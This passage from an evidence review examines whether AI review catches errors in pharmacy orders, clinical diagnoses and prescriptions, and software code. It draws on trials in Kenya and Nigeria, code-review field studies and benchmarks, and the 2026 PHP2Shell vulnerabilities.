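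The test covered only directions with a single dose and schedule. These make up more than 98% of the total, but the excluded directions, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night, are more prone to error. Comparing the doctor's directions with the technician's version also can't catch a wrong dose that the doctor ordered and the technician copied faithfully, because the two versions match.

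### Is the order safe for this patient?

Catching the doctor's mistakes is the hardest of the three checks, because it requires knowledge of the patient. A dose that suits most adults may be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and a safe drug may become unsafe when taken with another. Hospital software has long used fixed rules to warn of such problems. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors ignore up to 95% of these alerts. An LLM can read the patient's notes as well as the list of drugs, so it might raise fewer irrelevant warnings.

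To test this idea, Ong and colleagues wrote 40 realistic cases from 16 medical specialties and planted 91 errors in them, 29 of which could have caused serious harm. The cases were complicated, with a median of 13 drug orders each. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM that is now very old.

| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
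|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Share of reported problems that were right | 52% | 35% | 57% |

With six pharmacists, the difference between the three arrangements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). If it is real, it is encouraging, because pharmacists found more errors with the AI's help and did not simply pass on its false alarms. About two-thirds of the problems the AI raised on its own were wrong, compared with 43% of those raised by pharmacists using it, which was slightly lower than when they worked alone. With the AI, pharmacists found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found without it.

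In theory, the pharmacists and the AI together could have found about 74% of the errors if they missed errors independently and the pharmacists accepted every correct warning. They found fewer, possibly because the two tended to miss the same errors or because pharmacists dismissed some correct warnings. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The AI seems to have made pharmacists worse at finding dosing problems, one of the most common kinds. They found 52% of them alone and 43% with its help. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between hospitals and countries, and that a general-purpose model may not have learned from up-to-date dosing guides. Most of the models improved when the researchers gave them extra reference material to consult, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

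*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) takes a different approach to the same weakness. It describes PharmGraph-Auditor, which keeps its drug facts in a database outside the LLM. One part of the database holds limits that an order must satisfy, and another holds a network of linked facts. The LLM works through an order step by step and checks each step against the database, so a pharmacist can trace a warning back to its evidence. That should help pharmacists accept correct warnings more readily and dismiss wrong ones faster, but only a trial with working pharmacists could show whether it does.

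Most tests of LLMs on this task still resemble examinations. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese competition for pharmacists, and scored their responses against the official answers. Such a test can rank models, but a larger share of their flags would be false on a hospital ward, because most real orders have no problem to find, while competition questions usually do.

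Hospitals still have a practical reason to use AI, because checking orders by hand takes so much time. NUHS, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore, reports that its pharmacies spend about 310 staff-hours a week on this work, and it has introduced an AI platform that highlights the orders needing a pharmacist's attention. The platform adds a check if pharmacists still read every order. Reading only the highlighted orders would save much more time, but then nobody would look for errors in the rest.

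### Preventing an error instead of flagging it

Automation without AI is a useful comparison because hospitals have used it long enough to count errors before and after its introduction. In *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed a large Taiwanese hospital from 2017 to 2023 as it introduced computerised drug cabinets, barcode checks when nurses give medicines, and a counter where scanning a label lights up and unlocks only the right drawer.

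Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of medication orders to 0.0014%, or from 88 a month to 20. "Wrong drug" errors fell by 81%, as one would expect if staff can no longer open the wrong drawer. But "wrong strength" errors did not change significantly, although the locked drawers should have prevented those too.

The hospital's rates are suspiciously low. Yu and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate of 1.6%, about 250 times the hospital's rate before it introduced any of the technology. The hospital's figure comes from incident reports, so the most likely explanation is that staff did not notice or report most errors. If so, a change in reporting habits could have affected the rate as much as a change in safety did.

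Unlike AI review, a locked drawer works without anyone having to believe a warning. But it can only guide staff to where a drug should be. If someone has restocked the drawer with the wrong product, the drawer's light will still lead staff to it, and only a check of the pills will catch the mistake.

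## Does AI review of diagnoses and prescriptions help patients?

Doctors who read the notes afterwards sometimes judge that AI review improved diagnoses and treatment plans, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes patients healthier. The largest trial to measure patients' health found no clear effect, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In a Nigerian study, doctors who had examined the patients saw much less improvement than doctors who had only read the records.

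### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask. A system called AI Consult checks the notes that officers type into the electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

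When an officer finishes one part of the record, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now very old. It does this at several points, from the first complaint and vital signs to the diagnosis and prescription. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

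NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The AI could raise the alert only because someone had recorded the boy's heart rate, and Njeri had to examine him to find the problem.

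Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Checking earlier avoids this problem, but the AI may then comment on the patient's history before the officer settles on a diagnosis, in which case the diagnosis is no longer a fully independent first decision.

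### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. AI Consult also checked the other clinicians' notes without showing them its alerts, so the researchers knew what it would have flagged.

At first, the alerts made little difference. Both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, although only the clinicians with AI Consult could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it.

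A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. In the seven weeks after the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (margin of error 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In the month before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance.

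Many errors remained with AI Consult. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with it, compared with 57% without it. When the AI's final verdict on the treatment was green, they still found an error in about a third of visits, compared with two-thirds when it was red.

When two raters reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, so it probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious concern is that clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asks the right question but doesn't record the answer looks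 careless to a rater, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

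### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, with a different funder, that tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

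Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Experienced Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which cases counted.

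Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, margin of error 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more.

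The AI group again did better when the family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these better ratings of the notes as an improvement in the decisions themselves.

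The trial's data on specific decisions give that claim little support. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the AI and 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the AI and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, as could those for malaria drugs and child malnutrition. The software also let officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may partly have been rating the AI's writing.

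The one sign of a change in prescribing was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the AI, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. But the researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the saving could reflect cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer prescriptions.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted result favoured it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics whose patients differ in how often treatment fails. The table shows an invented example with two clinics and 1,000 patients in each group.

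| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 failures in 200 (4%) | 24 failures in 800 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 800 (1%) | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 16 failures in 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 failures in 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher in the AI group because most of that group's patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

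In the Kenyan trial, some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. The researchers had randomised officers rather than patients, so a few busy officers could put most of a clinic's patients in one group.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it comes from the trial's main analysis, not from a later attempt to improve the result. But it still can't rule out anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. There were only 196 failures in total, too few for most clinics to have a reliable estimate of their own, so the researchers used a method that draws each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Most clinics' estimates will therefore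 tend to favour the AI if the average does.

### What officers did after a red alert

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, together 92%. They rated it neutral in 40 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

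The physicians thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Officers rejected the advice 232 times, so most of the unjustified responses were not outright rejections. Even if every rejection and every case of full compliance was unjustified, at least 289 of the unjustified responses must have been partial compliance. Officers often seem to have acted on part of a sound alert and neglected the rest.

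Advice can be safe and appropriate even when the officer's original decision was acceptable, so the 92% is not a positive predictive value. The physicians also worked from the records, so they may have missed good reasons for leaving a decision alone. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

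The results seem more worrying for an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

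Clinicians may have followed bad advice less often than these figures suggest. The researchers re-examined the advice that had raised major safety concerns and found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. An error like that stays in the notes if the clinician does nothing, so the audit would count it as harmful advice taken up even if the clinician ignored the AI. Beneficial advice usually requires a change, so it counts as taken up only if the clinician acts.

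### Reading the notes and examining the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two ways of judging care. The study included 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker first saw each patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. This is a clean example of AI review because the researchers could compare a complete first decision with the revised one.

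Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of cases, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans. The share was about one percentage point lower after revision, which could be due to chance. In about half of cases they judged the two plans equally harmful, and in the rest they preferred the original almost as often as the revision.

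The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, by 2.5 percentage points from 38%. But the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

Abaluck and colleagues also had academic doctors judge the plans for 59 of the patients from the written records. The table compares their verdicts with those of the physicians who had examined those patients.

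| Effect of the AI's feedback, in percentage points | Doctors reading the records | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

The academic doctors clearly preferred the revised plans. None of the examining physicians' figures could be distinguished from no effect, though the two groups of doctors had fairly close figures for long-term harm. The researchers chose these patients because a physician had rated the original plan very harmful or rated the two plans very differently, so the figures do not describe patients in general.

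Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to treat it, although the clinics had instructed the AI to give it low priority. The academic doctors gave these prompts more credit than the examining physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. The examining physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment, or thought it irrelevant to the problem that had brought them in.

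Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, one of which was positive, a lower yield than the 11% found by testing adults with relevant symptoms. They also ordered 15 more urine tests, again with one positive, and 30 fewer malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. For the patient whose positive malaria test was missed, the AI had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

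The physicians were also an imperfect standard. Of 49 patients whose blood tests showed anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four, the same number as the health workers had before seeing the AI's comments.

### Why the advice helped so little

The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM to sort them, and 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Another 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, hardly better than the 53% expected from choosing at random.

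The two acceptance rates in the error formula were nearly equal. Health workers accepted 37% of the recommendations that would bring their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would move them further away. They could revise more than half of their prescriptions and still gain little, because many changes cancelled out. Agreement with the physician is only a rough measure of good care, since two reasonable plans can differ.

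Part of the problem was that the AI depended on the health workers' notes. To measure this, the researchers replaced the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and examination findings with the physicians', left the health workers' plans unchanged, and asked the AI for new comments. The AI's recommendations that matched the physician's choice of tests rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and those that went against it fell from 49 to 42. Its advice about prescriptions barely changed, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

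### What the record leaves out

An AI reviewer and a doctor reading the chart both see only what the clinician wrote down. Suppose a health worker diagnoses malaria in a feverish woman without asking whether she has pain when urinating. If pain isn't in the notes, both reviewers may find that the diagnosis fits them. A physician who asks her about pain may reach a different diagnosis. In the 2025 Penda study, two of the five safety reports from clinicians without AI Consult and one of the seven from clinicians with it involved missing information of this kind, so the AI could not have prevented the problem.

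Chart review can also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because reviewers may reward qualities that the AI encourages, such as fuller notes and textbook treatment. This may have happened in the Penda study, where the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the records but 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that using one LLM to judge notes shaped by another may have inflated the effect.

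Measuring patients' health avoids these problems, but it can miss real improvements. The 2025 raters found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. So most of the errors chart reviewers count either do no harm within two weeks or do harm that the follow-up did not detect. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and untreated high blood pressure may cause no symptoms for years.

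Patients' own reports can make bad care look better than good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who raters thought had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all rated appropriate. Some patients may have been satisfied because they got a drug they wanted but did not need.

### Could there still be a benefit?

The strongest reason not to conclude that AI Consult is useless is that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers chose its size by assuming the AI would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic for a tool that officers could ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

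Several features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. It excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a missed diagnosis might have mattered most. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, since half of Penda's clinicians at 15 of the clinics had been using it until four days before the trial. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so its officers may have had less room to improve than those at other clinics.

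The trial also added no incentives to follow the AI's advice. In the 2025 study, treatment errors did not clearly fall until Penda began coaching clinicians and tracking their responses. A service that installs the software without coaching and tracking may benefit less from it.

A newer model might give better advice. But the Nigerian results suggest that a reviewer could do more good by telling the clinician what to find out next, as in the alert about the baby's heart, than by suggesting another prescription.

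AI Consult's model costs 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, it costs about $8 per failure prevented, excluding staff time and the cost of building and maintaining the software. But the same data are consistent with no benefit. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, Marcus reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is generally more optimistic about medical AI, also found very little evidence that LLMs improve patients' health.

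A more practical test than a trial of 139,000 patients would follow people with a condition that is common, easy to measure and often overlooked, such as high blood pressure. Researchers could measure patients' blood pressure several months after visits with and without AI review. This would show whether patients benefit from the extra treatment that the academic doctors in Nigeria favoured.

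## What does AI code review catch, and do developers act on it?

AI reviewers find real defects in software, including some that had been in the code for years, but developers act on only a minority of their comments. Across 300 open-source projects, developers adopted about one in six of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with more than half of those that people suggested. The AI reviewers made so many more suggestions that developers adopted about the same number from each group.

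### How an AI reviewer reads a change

Most AI reviewers start when a programmer opens a pull request. As Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, the tool collects the changed lines, the code around them and information about which parts of the project depend on one another. An LLM looks for problems in this material. Some tools then filter out likely false alarms or rank the problems by severity. The results appear as a summary or as comments on particular lines.

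In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) describe one such tool, RevMate, which they built and tested at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Ubisoft, a video-game company. RevMate numbers the changed lines and asks GPT-4o to summarise them. One version then asks the model which functions it needs to see in full and where it needs more of the surrounding code, and fetches both from the project. The other version instead shows the model past review comments on similar code. The model drafts its comments, checks them against the changed code, and drops any that only describe the code, praise it or suggest no change.

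These design choices limit what the AI can catch. If RevMate doesn't fetch a function that the change breaks, the model is unlikely to notice the problem. The researchers also told the model not to comment on tests or error handling, which would be an odd choice for software in a medical device.

A missed defect in the code for a car's brakes or an infusion pump could kill someone, and a flaw in software that many organisations share can disrupt all of them at once. But almost none of the evidence on AI code review comes from certified safety-critical software. The studies below cover small practice programs, a browser, video games, Google's internal code and open-source projects. Makers of certified software generally follow stricter procedures for specifying and testing it, so there might be fewer defects left for an AI reviewer to catch. The reviewer might also miss a larger share of them,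 because correct behaviour can depend on hardware or documents that the model has not seen.

### An experiment with planted defects

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers who averaged 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 defects in 12 small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. Most of the defects were problems of structure or documentation. Only about a fifth of the defects in the Java programs and a third of those in the Python programs affected what the program did.

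The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they had no AI help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, now a very old model. In the third, they started from a review that pointed out every planted defect. The researchers said that an AI had produced this review, but they had written it themselves and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
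|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes taken (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the planted defects. It led them to report more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, other problems people found without AI averaged 1.8, and other problems GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious defects, including a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8.

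The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but there was no sign that AI saved time, even when its review was complete. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 alone found 42% of the planted defects on average. Together, developers and GPT-4 would have found about 71% if the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did without AI and had missed defects independently of GPT-4. Part of the shortfall may be due to both missing the same defects. The rest is probably because developers looked mainly where the AI had pointed. Developers without AI commented on 484 different lines across their 24 reviews, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371.

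The number of lines each developer commented on did not clearly change, but the choice of lines varied less between developers, because people who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same places. A team that assigns two people to review a change would therefore gain less from the second if both read the AI's comments first.

The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. The published estimates imply that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a planted defect. A current model would also find more of these defects than GPT-4 did. Developers kept nearly all the comments in the complete review, which gives some idea of how they would respond to a model that found more. But those comments were all correct, so this condition doesn't show whether developers would have rejected wrong ones.

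In all the AI conditions, developers saw the AI's comments before forming their own view. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after a person has finished theirs. That would keep the person's search independent, but it would take extra time, and the experiment did not test it.

### How often comments lead to changes

Field studies usually measure how often a comment leads to a change. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, 59 reviewers used RevMate for six weeks and judged about 1,600 of its comments. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) tracked AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written best practices. The largest study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations on GitHub from 2022 to November 2025.

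| Where | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | The human reviewer accepts it | 8.1% | – |
| Ubisoft | The human reviewer accepts it | 7.2% | – |
| Google | A later change resolves it | about 40% | – |
| 300 GitHub projects | Developers adopt the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| 300 GitHub projects, human-written code | A change addresses the opening round of comments | 24.5% | 47.6% |

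The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. They may also differ because AutoCommenter's comments concern written rules, which are probably easier to check than a claim about a bug. Developers clicked a feedback button on only about 10% of those comments, so Google could not have learned the 40% figure from that feedback.

Such data are hard for outsiders to collect. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, evaluated its own AI reviewer, RovoDev, using logs and user feedback, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires access to a working system. Zhong and colleagues used public records instead. To decide whether a later change addressed a comment written in plain language, they used a method from an earlier study of AI review in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. They showed an LLM the comment and the change and asked whether the two matched.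 They checked 50 of the LLM's answers by hand and agreed with all of them.

At Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers decided whether each AI comment was worth making. They rejected most of them, though they marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as useful tips. The comments they accepted were as likely as human comments to lead to a revision (74% and 73%). This filtering took fairly little time. Reviewers spent a median of 43 seconds per change on the AI's comments and accepted about one comment for every five changes, or roughly three and a half minutes per accepted comment.

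On GitHub, developers adopted about as many code suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, although they adopted a much smaller share of the AI suggestions. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions that included replacement code, and people made 25,673. At the adoption rates in the table, developers adopted about 14,600 of the AI suggestions and 14,500 of the human ones. But they also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,000 from people.

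AI reviewers seem to have contributed far more defect fixes than human reviewers. Developers adopted about 5,500 AI suggestions and about 330 human suggestions that an LLM had classified as fixing a defect. This comparison favors the AI because it leaves out bugs that reviewers described only in words, and people offered replacement code in only 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for AI reviewers. The figures also don't show how serious the defects were.

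### Was the ignored comment wrong, trivial or inconvenient?

An AI review comment may be right even if the developer doesn't act on it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. Of these, 29% were incorrect, and another 16% were unnecessary or raised a problem that somebody had already dealt with.

In about 44% of cases, developers seem to have agreed that there was a problem. They fixed it in a different way (24%), said they had fixed it although the researchers found no matching change (11%), or put it off (about 9%). In another 10%, they preferred a different approach or style. The adoption rate therefore understates how often the AI raised a valid concern, especially because it counts a different fix as a rejection.

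These replies may not represent the other ignored comments. About 85% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, so in most cases developers didn't record what they thought. Developers may bother to reply when a comment is plainly wrong or raises something important enough to discuss.

Reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft accepted about 18% of comments on refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) but only about 5% of comments on how the code worked, which made up at least 79% of the total. More of the comments about bugs may have been wrong. They may also have been harder to check, since a reviewer can often judge a suggestion to tidy code at a glance but may have to trace a supposed bug through several files. If reviewers rejected some of these comments to avoid that work, they may have dismissed the ones that mattered most. There was no such gap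 in the GitHub data, where developers adopted 16.8% of the AI's suggested improvements and 16.7% of its suggested fixes for defects.

A team could learn more by keeping the comments it rejects and comparing them with the bugs users report over the following year. A rejected comment that described one of those bugs was a missed warning. If no matching bug was reported, that would be weaker evidence that the team was right to reject the comment, because the defect might still be there.

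### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks test what the AI can detect, whether or not developers act on its comments. Zhang and colleagues built one called c-CRAB from 184 pull requests and 234 comments that human reviewers had made on them. For each comment, they used an LLM to write an automatic test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. An AI tool reviews the pull request, a separate coding AI revises the code using the tool's comments, and the researchers run the test. If the test passes, the tool gets credit for finding the problem.

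| Tool | Comments made | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% |
| All four together | 3,528 | 41.5% |

At least one tool found the problem in 97 of the 234 cases. If the tools had missed problems independently, and every problem were equally hard, together they would have found about 160. Claude Code alone found about 75, so adding the other three tools would catch about 22 more problems but produce 2,192 extra comments to read.

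Despite the tools' low scores, two of the researchers judged 84% of the 92 comments they examined to be useful. The benchmark gives no credit for a real problem that the human reviewer didn't mention, and it can fail a comment that identifies the right problem but suggests a different fix. In one case, the reviewer had asked for a database field that could hold text of any length. Claude Code said the existing 200-character limit might be too short, but it suggested raising the limit rather than removing it, so it failed the test.

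About four-fifths of the tests check for a particular change in the code rather than running it. On the 42 tests that ran the code, three of the tools each scored 38% and Devin scored 31%. The tools did better on bugs and unusual inputs than on design and documentation, which often depend on a project's own conventions. For safety, it is better to be strong on bugs and unusual inputs, although a poor design can cause bugs later.

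These scores date from early 2026 and are already out of date. In the later bug study by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed, although c-CRAB is a different test that also covers many matters of design and style. Scores of 20% or 30% from tools built on older models are a poor guide for a team choosing a reviewer today.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

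Around 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run their own code on a website's server. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif had found them in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

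An outside security audit had already found one of the two flaws in 2024, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix. Some options might have broken existing websites or required changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few engineers who understood that part of the code were busy, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, called this "a structural failure", as Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*.

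The warning about this flaw had come without a reason to act on it. Calif's researchers used AI to help build working attacks, and a demonstrated flaw is much harder to put off fixing than a theoretical one. AI reviewers of ordinary code changes might likewise get more of their comments accepted by supplying a test that makes the program fail.

The other flaw may be a better example of AI catching what people had missed, though human experts had only limited time to look. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 problems from the 2024 audit, 17 of them relevant to security, but the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an earlier audit using Claude that found a 21-year-old PHP flaw. These cases show that AI can help experts find serious defects in heavily used code, but not how many false leads the experts had to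 reject or how many flaws remain.

Finding the flaws also created a danger, because anyone who learned of them before the fixes were ready could attack. The companies involved tried to keep them secret until then, but details leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, so some people probably knew about them before the leak. Mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

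Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the fixes. They largely avoided a wave of mass hacking, according to Whittaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the disruption probably did much less harm than leaving the flaws for attackers to find, especially since attackers can use AI too. Catching the flaws in code review would have been less disruptive still, because a reviewer who finds a flaw before the code goes into use can discuss it openly, and nobody has to shut down a website.

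### When AI also wrote the code

AI now writes much of the code itself, so an AI reviewer is not always checking a person's decision. In 2025, Google and Microsoft said AI wrote about 30% of their new code, according to Zhong and colleagues. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release.

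*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. When they are reviewed, AI tools do much of the work, and the people involved often direct the AI that wrote the code rather than check the result independently. Directing the AI can be hard. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues quote, an AI offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then told the reviewer that it could not create one.

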